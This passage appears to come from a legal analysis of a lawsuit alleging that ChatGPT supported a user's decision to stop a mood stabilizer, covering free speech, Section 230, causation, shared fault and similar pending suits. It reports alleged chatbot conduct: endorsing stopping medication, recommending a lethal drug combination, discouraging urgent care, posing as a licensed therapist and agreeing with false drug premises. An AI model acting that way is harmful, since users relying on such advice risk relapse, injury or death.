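The US Supreme Court rejected that approach in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a challenge to a California law that required pregnancy centers to give clients certain notices. The Court held that "professional speech" is not a separate category with weaker protection. States can still require professionals to disclose plain facts about their services, and can regulate professional conduct even when doing so incidentally affects speech. A surgeon, for example, must explain the risks of an operation because operating without informed consent would be an assault.

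The post *Chiles v. Salazar* on Notice & Comment, a Yale law journal's blog, points out that *NIFLA* did not involve talk therapy. The Supreme Court took up talk therapy in March 2026, in the case *Chiles v. Salazar*. Colorado had prohibited licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talked with her clients, argued that the ban restricted her speech. The lower courts had called her therapy professional conduct and upheld the ban under a lenient test.

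The justices ruled for her eight to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that speech does not become conduct just because a state calls it "treatment." He also found that Colorado had taken sides by letting counselors support a young client's gender transition but not help a client who wanted to avoid one. The Court sent the case back for much stricter review.

OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT, like Chiles, only produces words. The *Chiles* decision weakens older cases that treated spoken therapy as medical conduct, and Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that it will affect other laws on medical practice. OpenAI could also cite *Hines v. Pardue* (2024), in which a federal appeals court ruled for a Texas veterinarian who had advised pet owners by email. Texas required a physical examination first, and the court held that this rule violated his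 right to free speech. But the veterinarian had a license, so the court did not decide whether Texas could require one.

That difference matters because Gorsuch distinguished Colorado's ban from ordinary licensing. Licensing laws, he wrote, have traditionally dealt with a professional's qualifications, not their point of view. Section 2052 fits that description, since it forbids an unlicensed person to treat a patient whether the treatment is telling him to keep taking lithium or telling him to stop. States have also licensed doctors for much longer than counselors. The US Supreme Court upheld a medical licensing law in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), while the first state law on licensing counselors dates to 1976, according to the opinion in *Chiles*.

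In a separate opinion, Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that a law that restricts medical speech without favoring a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question." She suggested that courts may not need to apply the strictest review to such laws. The Ninth Circuit upheld California's licensing of psychologists in *National Association for the Advancement of Psychoanalysis v. California Board of Psychology* (2000). Its main reasons were that psychoanalysis is treatment rather than speech, which is hard to defend after *Chiles*, and that the law did not dictate what therapists said to patients, which still seems sound.

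The license requirement will therefore probably survive for individualized medical advice, but the Supreme Court has not said which test applies when the advice consists only of words. Gorsuch noted several times that Chiles did not prescribe medication. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards*, which is critical of the decision, acknowledges that Gorsuch claimed to limit the decision to treatments that consist only of speech. The dispute over whether choosing a dose counts as prescribing therefore matters here too.

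The strength of the free speech defense also depends on which claim Rosenthal brings. Gorsuch treated malpractice suits as less dangerous to speech than Colorado's law, because patients must prove that a breach of duty injured them. An ordinary negligence claim requires the same proof. Negligence per se protects speech somewhat less, because Rosenthal could use the licensing violation in place of other proof of carelessness.

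If an injunction barred ChatGPT from encouraging users to stop psychiatric drugs but let it encourage them to continue, OpenAI could argue that the order favored one viewpoint, as Colorado's law did. An order against all individualized dosing advice would avoid that objection but restrict more speech.

### Is ChatGPT's output OpenAI's speech?

These arguments assume that a chatbot's reply is speech. In a 2025 ruling in a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida was not ready to accept this. She wrote that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech," Futurism reports. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

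The main argument against protection is that no person meant to say the words. TLPC (2025), a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief in that case that a language model produces text statistically and does not intend to express anything. The clinic compared this with copyright law, which does not protect works without a human author. The comparison is imperfect because copyright rewards authors, while the First Amendment also protects people who want to read or listen.

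Free speech advocates and technology companies disagree with the clinic. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free speech group FIRE supported an appeal over whether AI output is protected speech. The trade association NetChoice reads *Chiles* as preventing states from treating restrictions on AI recommendations as mere regulation of business conduct. But the speaker in *Chiles* was a human counselor, so the decision doesn't resolve the clinic's objection.

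OpenAI's best argument is that ChatGPT's replies are its speech because its employees decide how ChatGPT should respond, through training and written rules, much as editors set a newspaper's policy. But this argument could hurt the company, because if the reply about Rosenthal's mood stabilizer expressed OpenAI's views, OpenAI is responsible for the medical advice in it. OpenAI has a better defense under Section 2052 if nobody there intended the reply, though that would weaken its claim that the reply was its speech.

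OpenAI could avoid some of this difficulty by relying on its users' right to receive information. According to Tech Justice Law Project, the Florida judge accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' First Amendment rights. Users' rights would be a natural argument against an injunction, which would affect millions of people who want answers about their health, but a less convincing one against a claim for damages by a user who says the answers hurt him.

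### Section 230

Section 230, a US federal law, protects online services from liability for content supplied by others. OpenAI reportedly included it among its defenses against the Raine family. The protection covers information from "another information content provider," and the law defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

A forum that hosts a stranger's bad advice about lithium is therefore usually safe from a lawsuit over that advice. ChatGPT's replies are different because OpenAI's own system composes them. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses this protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The site had required people looking for housing to answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation. If ChatGPT turned Rosenthal's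 description of his symptoms into a dose, it contributed much more to the content than Roommates.com did by asking those questions.

OpenAI could argue that a model only rearranges what other people wrote, since it learned from their text, and that Rosenthal supplied the facts about himself. This argument would be most persuasive if ChatGPT had searched the web and quoted a page about drug interactions. It is much less persuasive when applied to a reply telling Rosenthal that his plan to stop a drug was reasonable, because nobody had written that about him.

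No appellate court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot generates. The closest ruling is *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), which involved a ten-year-old girl who died after trying a dangerous challenge. TikTok's algorithm had recommended videos to her that other users had made. A federal appeals court treated the recommendations as TikTok's own speech and held that Section 230 did not protect them. A company whose chatbot writes the content itself should have an even weaker claim to protection. However, other courts have disagreed with *Anderson*, and it does not bind California judges.

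*Anderson* also shows why OpenAI would find it hard to use Section 230 and the First Amendment together. To claim free speech protection for ChatGPT's replies as its own expression, OpenAI would have to say that it is the speaker, but Section 230 protects it only if someone else is. Defendants can plead inconsistent defenses, but a judge is unlikely to accept both for the same message.

### AB 316 and the claim that the AI acted on its own

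California law bars OpenAI from arguing that ChatGPT gave the advice on its own, against the company's wishes and instructions. Under AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026, after the events that led to Rosenthal's hospitalization. California statutes do not apply to earlier conduct unless legislators make clear that they should, and AB 316 contains no statement to that effect. Rosenthal could argue that the law only changes what a defendant may say at trial, and that his trial would take place after it took effect. Courts apply new trial procedures to earlier events, but not if this would increase a defendant's liability for past conduct.

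The California Supreme Court took that view in *Elsner v. Uveges* (2004), about a roofer who fell when scaffolding collapsed. A law passed after the accident let injured workers use workplace safety rules to prove negligence against companies other than their employer. The court refused to apply the law to his accident because that would have expanded the contractor's duties after the fact. OpenAI would make the same argument if losing the autonomy defense could change the outcome. AB 316 could still apply to any harmful advice Rosenthal received in 2026.

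Rosenthal may not need the newer law, because the defense that an AI acted autonomously was weak under the older law too. Companies are generally responsible for the systems they build and run, and software can't be sued in their place. When Air Canada suggested in 2024 that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own actions, a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to compensate a customer for the chatbot's mistake about fares.

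AB 316 also leaves OpenAI most of its other defenses. The company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that ChatGPT's advice did not cause it, or that others, including Rosenthal, share the blame.

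## What would Rosenthal have to prove about the cause of the hospitalization?

To win damages on any of his claims, Rosenthal must prove that OpenAI's wrongful conduct helped cause his mental health crisis. If he would have entered the hospital anyway, OpenAI owes him nothing for the stay, even if ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license and did it badly.

### The substantial factor test

California jurors decide causation with the substantial factor test. *CACI No. 430. Causation* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), the standard instruction that judges read to jurors, defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would say contributed to the harm. It must be more than a remote or trivial factor, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. Under a companion instruction, reissued in July (Judicial Council of California, 2026), a careless defendant can't avoid responsibility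 just because another person, condition or event also contributed. Rosenthal therefore doesn't need to show that ChatGPT alone made him ill.

He does need to show that things would have gone differently without OpenAI's conduct. The optional last sentence of the main instruction states that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. OpenAI will want the judge to read it to the jury. In *Soule*, the case about the driver's broken ankles, the California Supreme Court held that General Motors had a right to an instruction on whether the crash would have broken the ankles anyway.

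If the evidence is evenly balanced, OpenAI wins. Rosenthal will also need an expert, because California courts require one when the cause of an injury is too complex for jurors to judge from ordinary experience. In *Webster v. Claremont Yoga* (2018), a woman who blamed a yoga instructor for her injuries lost because she had no expert on causation. The cause of a psychiatric relapse is at least as hard for jurors to determine as the cause of her injuries.

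The comparison also depends on what OpenAI should have done instead. Under the licensing theory, ChatGPT should have refused to advise Rosenthal and sent him to his doctor. Under an ordinary negligence theory, it could have answered as long as it clearly warned him about the risks of stopping. Rosenthal might have ignored a refusal and asked a search engine or another chatbot. A clear warning might have been more likely to change his mind, so causation could be easier to prove under the negligence theory.

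### From the chats to the hospital

Rosenthal's lawyers have to connect five events, and a gap between any two of them could defeat the claim about the mood stabilizer.

| What Rosenthal must show | Evidence that would help him | Evidence that would hurt him |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT advised him to stop or change a drug, or supported his decision to | Complete, dated chat logs | Replies urging him to call his doctor first |
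| He relied on the reply | Messages that show him undecided before it and firm afterward | An earlier text to a friend saying he had quit |
| He stopped or changed the drug | Missed refills, or little of the drug in his blood at admission | Regular refills and a normal blood level |
| This made his condition worse | Notes from his prescriber showing that he was stable beforehand | Signs of a new episode before his last dose |
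| The worse condition put him in the hospital | Admission notes that mention missed medication | Admission notes that give another reason |

The chat logs are the obvious evidence to check first, and they may include messages Rosenthal deleted. In 2025, a judge in the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would normally have erased. The order ran from mid-May to late September, so it covers the first months of Rosenthal's reported use.

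Reliance is probably the hardest part for Rosenthal to prove. Samanyolu Haber reports only that ChatGPT supported his decision to stop the drug. Support can still be a cause, since a person who has nearly made up his mind may wait if someone objects, but Rosenthal has to persuade jurors that he would have waited. Encouragement leaves much less evidence of its effect than a tapering schedule does. The parents in the epilepsy case have an easier task, because their lawyers can compare the schedule that ChatGPT allegedly designed with the pills their daughter took each week.

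The prescriber's testimony could help either side. If Rosenthal had never complained about the drug before June 2025, his decision to stop taking it looks more like the result of ChatGPT's influence. If he had complained about side effects for a year and the doctor had warned him not to stop, OpenAI can argue that one more warning would have made no difference.

Pharmacy records show which drugs he collected but not whether he took them. Blood tests are better evidence for some drugs, such as lithium and valproate, two common mood stabilizers whose levels doctors routinely measure. A near-zero result at admission would be hard for OpenAI to dispute.

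Hospital staff may also have recorded what they thought caused the crisis. In the Winters case, one of the doctors who treated him for a blocked lung artery allegedly blamed ChatGPT's advice to rest in a recliner, Hansen reports. No similar opinion appears in the press accounts of Rosenthal's case. His involuntary placement should at least have produced detailed records, because doctors have to document their reasons for holding a patient.

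### Rival explanations

OpenAI's simplest alternative explanation is that Rosenthal was already ill. That would not by itself excuse the company. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3928. Unusually Susceptible Plaintiff* (2025), jurors must compensate a person for harm the defendant caused even if a healthy person would not have suffered it. But the defendant pays only for what it made worse. Advocate Magazine's *The eggshell plaintiff* quotes the related instruction on existing physical or emotional conditions, under which jurors award damages for the effect of the wrongful conduct "on that condition." If Rosenthal had been hospitalized before, the experts will argue about how much of the 2025 stay was new harm.

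OpenAI can also argue that Rosenthal had decided to quit, or had already quit, before he asked ChatGPT. The order of events matters more than his state of mind. If he had missed only a few doses when he asked, he can argue that a responsible answer would have led him to restart in time. That argument is much weaker if he had been off the drug for several weeks.

Other drugs could make the cause harder to prove. A stimulant for attention deficit could have contributed to an episode, and so could recreational drugs, which a hospital toxicology screen might have detected. But if ChatGPT helped him choose the drug that harmed him, blaming that drug would not help OpenAI.

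Attributing the hospitalization to heavy use of the chatbot poses problems for both sides. Steakin (2025) reports in *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* that a Wisconsin man with no previous diagnosis alleges ChatGPT led to his spending more than 60 days in hospital for manic episodes and delusions. His claim is unproven, but if it is right, a chatbot can help cause a crisis without any change in medication. That would support Rosenthal's allegations about praise and dependence but undermine the claim that drug advice was responsible.

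Rosenthal may also have stopped the drug because he was already becoming manic in the summer of 2025. People entering a manic episode often sleep little, write a great deal and feel too well to need medicine, so his long sessions with ChatGPT and his decision to stop the drug could both have been symptoms. The times of his messages could help settle this, because they would show whether he had begun staying up all night before he stopped taking it.

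Rosenthal's expert does not have to rule out every other possible cause of the hospitalization. In *Cooper v. Takeda* (2015), a man with bladder cancer blamed the diabetes drug Actos, and a trial judge threw out the verdict in his favor partly because his expert had not excluded other causes. An appeals court restored the verdict, holding that the possibility of another cause was not enough to disqualify the expert. OpenAI would need evidence that a particular alternative cause applied to Rosenthal.

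### Relapse after stopping a mood stabilizer

The studies below concern people with bipolar disorder, but the press accounts do not clearly say that Rosenthal has it, and doctors also prescribe mood stabilizers for other conditions. Which mood stabilizer is involved also matters. *Discontinuation of psychotropic medication*, a review of the evidence on stopping psychiatric drugs, lists lithium, valproate, lamotrigine and carbamazepine as mood stabilizers, but most of the useful figures are for lithium.

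Among patients who stop lithium after doing well on it for a long time, about half relapse within five months, according to *What Patients with Bipolar Disorder Need to Know about Lithium*. A relapse that fast would fit Rosenthal's reported timeline.

*Lithium-discontinuation-induced treatment refractoriness revisited* cites research by Baldessarini and colleagues, who found that patients who stopped lithium over 1 to 15 days had a higher risk of relapse than those who took longer. If ChatGPT supported Rosenthal's decision to stop without telling him to taper, his expert could identify that omission as a separate cause of harm.

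The Swedish study *Clinical course and need for hospital admission after lithium discontinuation* compared patients' hospital admissions in the two years before they stopped lithium with the two years after. Average admissions roughly doubled, from 0.44 to 0.95 per patient, and the increase came from patients with bipolar I disorder (the type with full manic episodes) or a related condition. Patients who stopped without consulting a doctor had more admissions. This would be some of Rosenthal's best evidence, but people sometimes quit a drug because they are already getting worse, so the doubling may overstate the effect of stopping.

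Even a doubled risk may not be enough. Another study followed 89 pregnant patients with bipolar disorder, and *Prescribing Patterns for the Treatment of Bipolar Disorder in Pregnancy* reports that those who stopped their mood stabilizers had twice the risk of a new episode. Suppose that 60 of 100 people who stop a drug relapse, compared with 30 of 100 who continue. About 30 of the 60 would have relapsed anyway. The chance that stopping caused any one of those relapses is therefore

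(60 − 30) / 60 = 50%

which is a tie, and Rosenthal loses a tie. If only 20 of the people who continued had relapsed, the figure would be about 67%, and he would win. A federal appeals court applied this reasoning to a California claim in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), where it required families who blamed a morning sickness drug for birth defects to show that the drug more than doubled the risk.

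Rosenthal's expert could refine the group figure using his medical history. Several stable years on the drug, or a relapse after a previous attempt to stop, would raise the probability well above 50%. The calculation also ignores timing. In the pregnancy study, the median time to a new episode was less than a quarter as long among those who stopped as among those who continued. A crisis that came years early is still an injury, though OpenAI would argue that it should pay only for the time he lost.

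OpenAI could cite some literature to argue that stopping medication can be a reasonable choice. *Practice Guidelines for Bipolar Disorder by the JSMD* (Japanese Society of Mood Disorders) gives only a weak recommendation that stable patients on a single drug continue taking it. But it still recommends continuing, and *Discontinuation of psychotropic medication* advises a thorough review of the individual patient's illness before deciding. Rosenthal can argue that ChatGPT could not have carried out such a review.

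### Tests of chatbot health advice

Research on chatbots can help show that bad medical advice was foreseeable. It is much less useful for showing that Rosenthal received bad advice.

The most relevant experiment may be a randomized Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Researchers gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked what was probably wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, including GPT-4o, and the others used whatever source they liked. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than those using other sources.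 Many had left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's replies.

Both sides could use these results. Rosenthal can argue that a company can't judge the safety of its product by how well the model does on medical questions alone. OpenAI can point out that people who used other sources did no better, which suggests that Rosenthal might have made the same decision after an ordinary web search. The participants were also acting out scenarios, usually in a single sitting, without months of prior conversation or a psychiatric drug they wanted to quit.

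Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health in 2026 with 60 scenarios written by clinicians. They varied details such as the patient's race and whether a relative played down the symptoms, which produced 960 replies. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognized obvious ones such as strokes, but in some cases of a dangerous complication of diabetes it recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two. Winters's complaint cites research with a similar figure, according to Hansen. ChatGPT Health did not exist when Rosenthal entered the hospital, so the result is weak evidence about the replies he read. The Oxford team used GPT-4o, which Rosenthal may also have used, but OpenAI had updated it since the experiment.

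A 2025 study is closer to his allegation that ChatGPT went along with him. Shan Chen and colleagues asked five models to write misleading advice about drugs, such as a note telling people to replace Tylenol with acetaminophen because of new side effects. Tylenol is acetaminophen, and the models could match the names when asked. OpenAI's models, including GPT-4o, still wrote the note every time. The researchers did not test doses or drug interactions, and a request to write a note differs from a patient's question. But the study shows that a model can agree with a false premise even when it has the right information, which an accuracy score would not measure.

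If Rosenthal's logs contain a reckless reply from ChatGPT, he hardly needs the studies to prove it. These percentages don't measure the probability that ChatGPT misled him, so a 52% failure rate in someone else's test won't help him if the logs show a careful reply.

### Shared fault

If Rosenthal proves causation, OpenAI can still argue that he was partly to blame. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026) requires the company to prove that he was careless and that his carelessness was a substantial factor in his harm. Jurors then assign him a percentage of the fault, and the judge reduces his damages by that percentage. *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* applies the same reduction to strict product liability claims.

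OpenAI would say that a reasonable adult calls their doctor before quitting a psychiatric drug, especially when ChatGPT carries a notice that it can make mistakes. Rosenthal's side could reply that ChatGPT encouraged the trust that OpenAI would call careless.

OpenAI probably can't blame Rosenthal for how he managed his illness before he asked for help. In *Harb v. City of Bakersfield*, a doctor had a stroke while driving, and police thought he was drunk, which delayed his treatment. The defendants argued that he had neglected his high blood pressure. Justice Franson (2015) wrote for the appeals court that people who give aid can't reduce their liability by blaming the patient for needing it. To use that rule, Rosenthal would have to persuade the judge that ChatGPT was giving him something like medical aid. The rule would not cover any decision he made during or after the chats to stop the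 drug.

OpenAI might also blame the prescriber, perhaps for failing to explain the danger of stopping suddenly. OpenAI could still have to pay the prescriber's share of economic damages (measurable losses such as medical bills and lost income) as well as its own. But under *Civil Code section 1431.2*, each defendant pays only its own share of non-economic damages. In *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), the California Supreme Court applied that limit even though the injured worker could not sue the employer, who was also at fault.

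The hypothetical award used earlier was $300,000 for bills and lost income plus $2 million for suffering. Suppose jurors put 50% of the fault on OpenAI, 30% on Rosenthal and 20% on the prescriber, who is not a defendant.

| Damages | Full amount | Share OpenAI must pay | OpenAI pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | $300,000 | 70% (everything except Rosenthal's share) | $210,000 |
| Non-economic | $2,000,000 | 50% (its own share only) | $1,000,000 |
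| Total | $2,300,000 | | $1,210,000 |

If jurors instead cleared the prescriber and put 70% of the fault on OpenAI, the company would pay $1,610,000. Blaming the prescriber would therefore save it $400,000. Rosenthal could pursue that money only by suing his doctor, and the one-year deadline for a malpractice suit may already have passed.

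## How have similar private claims against chatbot makers fared?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided that a chatbot maker practiced medicine, law or any other profession without a license. The suits over ChatGPT's medical advice are all pending. The best-known earlier case alleging unlicensed therapy, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, settled. The judge issued one important ruling before the settlement, but it dealt with product liability and free speech.

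### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented personalities, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with the service's chatbots. She also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas.

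Garcia's complaint alleges that the chatbots passed themselves off as a real person, a lover and a licensed psychotherapist. She did not sue separately for unlicensed practice, and seems to have used the therapy allegation mainly to support a claim under Florida's law against deceptive business practices. She also pleaded negligence per se, but based that claim on laws against the sexual exploitation of children.

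Her theory about therapy was therefore closer to holding out, or presenting oneself as licensed, than to treatment. A character that claims to have a license deceives people even if it never gives them real therapy. Rosenthal's reported case is nearly the opposite, since he describes detailed treatment advice but apparently no claim by ChatGPT to be a doctor.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of her other claims continue, including strict product liability, negligence, negligence per se and deceptive practices. She found that the company owed a duty of care under Florida law because it had created a foreseeable risk of harm by releasing the app to the public. That reasoning would help Rosenthal if OpenAI denied owing him a duty of care.

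Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for her complaints about ideas in the conversations. Conway was not ready to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech, though she left room to reconsider once there was more evidence. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 in its motion, so the ruling does not help OpenAI's opponents against that defense.

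Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, stressed that the judge had also kept the two founders in the case. It thought that decision could matter in later suits against founders who play a large part in a harmful product. Plaintiffs suing in California can more easily keep OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a case because he lives there, so the state's courts clearly have jurisdiction over him.

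Conway had to decide only whether the company's alleged conduct, if Garcia could prove it, might be deceptive, not whether a chatbot can practice psychotherapy. In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence about the supposed therapists, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling.

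### Sam Nelson's overdose

Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on May 12, 2026, over the death of their son, Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old college student. He died on May 31, 2025, from a combination of alcohol, the sedative Xanax and kratom, a plant-based drug with some opioid-like effects.

According to Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, ChatGPT coached Sam that day to mix kratom and Xanax and recommended a lethal dose that he had not asked for. It then allegedly missed the signs that he was dying and did not tell him to get medical help. Recommending a dose unprompted looks more like prescribing than answering a dosage question does. But the lawyers' account of the advice does not mention alcohol, so OpenAI could argue that Sam added that dangerous ingredient himself.

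Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) reports that the complaint portrays ChatGPT as an unlicensed medical adviser and a "drug coach." The term "drug coach" suggests recreational use, which could weaken the claim that ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license.

The parents' lawyers also mix unlicensed practice with malpractice, which depends on how bad the advice was. One of the lawyers, Matthew Bergman, said that ChatGPT gave advice like a medical professional despite having no license, which is a point about unlicensed practice. He then moved to malpractice, saying that a licensed doctor who did the same would face severe consequences. The parents could win on bad advice alone, and that verdict would leave Rosenthal's licensing question open.

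### Scott Winters's negligence per se claim

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor who lives in Florida, sued on July 21, 2026. He nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, usually a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs. He says in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that he had serious symptoms for six weeks while ChatGPT attributed them to something else.

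His complaint, published by Tech Justice Law, alleges that ChatGPT told him to keep resting in a recliner and not to consider his dizzy spells serious until he had at least eight to ten more. On July 13, 2025, he asked about tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT called it very likely minor. Hours later, he was rushed to intensive care with clots in both lungs.

Winters's chats show how general information can turn into individualized advice. He first asked how two of his conditions were related and whether it was typical for a man in his mid-fifties to have both, questions a reference book could have answered. In February 2025 he asked whether certain prostate test results fit a particular diagnosis. ChatGPT answered, then asked whether the results were his own and whether he wanted a treatment plan, including medications, for his symptoms. If Rosenthal's logs contain a similar offer, he could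 argue that ChatGPT, not he, turned the conversation into a consultation.

The complaint also says that an April 2025 update let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations automatically. Rosenthal reportedly started using ChatGPT two months later. If that feature was on, replies about his medication may have reflected what he wrote in unrelated chats. His lawyers should look for this in discovery, because it would be good evidence that the advice was tailored to him.

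Winters relies on Section 2052 in two of his eight causes of action. In the fifth, for negligence, he addresses each of the four requirements for negligence per se. In the sixth, under the UCL, he alleges that the same violation is an unlawful business practice and adds a violation of the psychology licensing law. A judge who refused to presume carelessness from a licensing violation could still let the UCL claim proceed. The UCL requires a loss of money or property, and Winters points to the personal data he gave OpenAI in exchange for using ChatGPT.

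*Brown v. Shyne* would be a problem for the negligence per se claim, because Winters alleges that the licensing violation caused his embolism but does not explain how a license would have changed the advice. He mostly describes wrong and dangerous advice, which would support an ordinary negligence claim without Section 2052. A judge could therefore let his case go to trial without deciding whether OpenAI practiced medicine.

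Winters relies in the alternative on California's newer law on AI products that pose as clinicians. OpenAI can easily object that the law took effect on January 1, 2026, more than five months after his embolism.

One passage in the complaint could help Rosenthal more than Winters. To show that OpenAI does not qualify for California's exemption for unlicensed alternative practitioners, the complaint quotes some of the acts that disqualify a person, including recommending that a patient stop taking a drug prescribed by a licensed practitioner. Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT did something close to this. OpenAI would focus on the word "recommends," since press accounts describe ChatGPT as supporting a decision Rosenthal had already made.

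The complaint says that OpenAI did *not* do these things. This must be a drafting mistake, because OpenAI would lose the exemption by doing them. The complaint also cites statutes for suing on behalf of the dead and refers to a "fatal injury" in California, although Winters survived and lives in Florida. His lawyers may have reused text from their death cases. OpenAI could raise these errors in a demurrer, but a judge would almost certainly let Winters correct them.

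His negligent undertaking claim is against Altman alone. He alleges that Altman personally took over safety preparations for GPT-4o before its release and cut months of work to days. The press accounts of Rosenthal's case don't mention any claim against Altman.

### The epilepsy suit

The case closest to Rosenthal's is the suit that the parents of the Seattle woman with epilepsy filed on October 27, 2026. They also allege unlicensed practice of medicine, based on ChatGPT's tapering schedule. Their daughter died earlier that year, Law360 reports.

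In both cases, a patient reduced or stopped a prescribed drug, allegedly with ChatGPT's help. Both may involve residents of Washington State. If a judge decides whether California or Washington law governs the daughter's case, the reasoning should apply to much of Rosenthal's case.

Her parents should find causation easier to prove. Reducing epilepsy medication is a well-known cause of seizures, which can be fatal, while bipolar episodes return for many reasons, even in patients who take their medication. OpenAI could argue that a gradual reduction was safer than stopping at once. That argument would help only if she had already decided to stop and would have stopped more abruptly without the schedule.

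If any of the advice dates from 2026, the parents may also be able to use AB 316 and the newer law on AI products that pose as clinicians. Both laws came too late to apply to what Rosenthal read before his hospitalization.

The table compares these three cases with Rosenthal's. All four are pending, and none appears to have produced a ruling on licensing.

| Case | Alleged advice | Injury | Role of the license theory |
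|---|---|---|---|
| Turner-Scott, May 2026 | Mix Xanax and kratom, with a suggested dose | Fatal overdose | Complaint calls ChatGPT an unlicensed medical adviser |
| Winters, July 2026 | Rest at home instead of getting medical care | Pulmonary embolism | Basis of a negligence per se claim and part of a UCL claim |
| Rosenthal, October 2026 | Drugs and doses, and support for stopping a mood stabilizer | Weeks in psychiatric care | Prominent in press accounts, which do not list his causes of action |
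| Epilepsy suit, October 2026 | A schedule for reducing anti-seizure medication | Death | Prominent in press accounts, which do not list the causes of action |

Michael Lines's case is also worth watching because his medical history resembles Rosenthal's. So (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* that Lines told ChatGPT about his bipolar diagnosis and prescribed drugs, and that it allegedly used this information to draw him in further during a mental health crisis. He later attempted suicide. His complaint includes a negligence claim based on the business code, so a ruling on it could address a psychiatric patient who had told ChatGPT about his condition. But his central accusation, as So reports it, is that ChatGPT kept him engaged, not that it advised him on which drugs to take.

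### Rulings in JCCP 5431

The main known ruling in the coordinated proceeding is procedural. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy brought together 12 cases from four counties, up from eight cases in the first request in November 2025. OpenAI supported coordination, but two sets of plaintiffs opposed it. One was the Raine family, who had sued months before most of the others and may have feared a delay.

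Murphy found the cases complex enough for special management and recommended San Francisco as the location. He named the First Appellate District, the state appeals court that covers the city, to review decisions in the proceeding. He did not decide whether any plaintiff had a valid claim.

The order did delay such a decision. Murphy paused all 12 cases until the coordinated proceeding had a trial judge, and he barred further work on pleading challenges, including demurrers. The two sides still had to discuss unresolved problems with discovery they had already begun.

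Murphy also left out Taylor Rose Knowlton's case, because he had no proof that anyone had given proper notice. Her name had only appeared on a spreadsheet that the plaintiffs emailed to the court. Anyone who wants to add Rosenthal's case will have to follow the formal procedure.

The proceeding has grown quickly since then. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen cases at the time of a July 24, 2026 hearing, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. The judge was still planning how to run litigation that could take years. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 cases on December 1.

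The court does not appear to have ruled on a demurrer in the proceeding by then, though it may have, since trial court orders often get no press coverage. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, also from December 1, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

The proceeding nevertheless already includes a licensing theory. Murphy's order includes the case of Zane Shamblin's parents, who allege that OpenAI was in effect practicing psychotherapy without a license. Their case could therefore produce the first ruling on such a theory, under the psychology licensing law. OpenAI would presumably object that software is not a person and that no employee wrote the messages, as it could in Rosenthal's case. Rosenthal could learn a lot from a ruling on those objections, but much less about whether choosing a dose is medical treatment, because the psychology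 law excludes prescribing drugs.

The judge may take up other issues before Section 2052. The plaintiffs' request for coordination, in the Superior Court of California file, presents the cases as product liability suits about features such as flattery, stored memories and prompts to keep talking. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) also describes cases like these as applying traditional product liability theories to a new technology. Judges in large proceedings usually start with questions that affect most of the plaintiffs, and Section 2052 affects only some of them.

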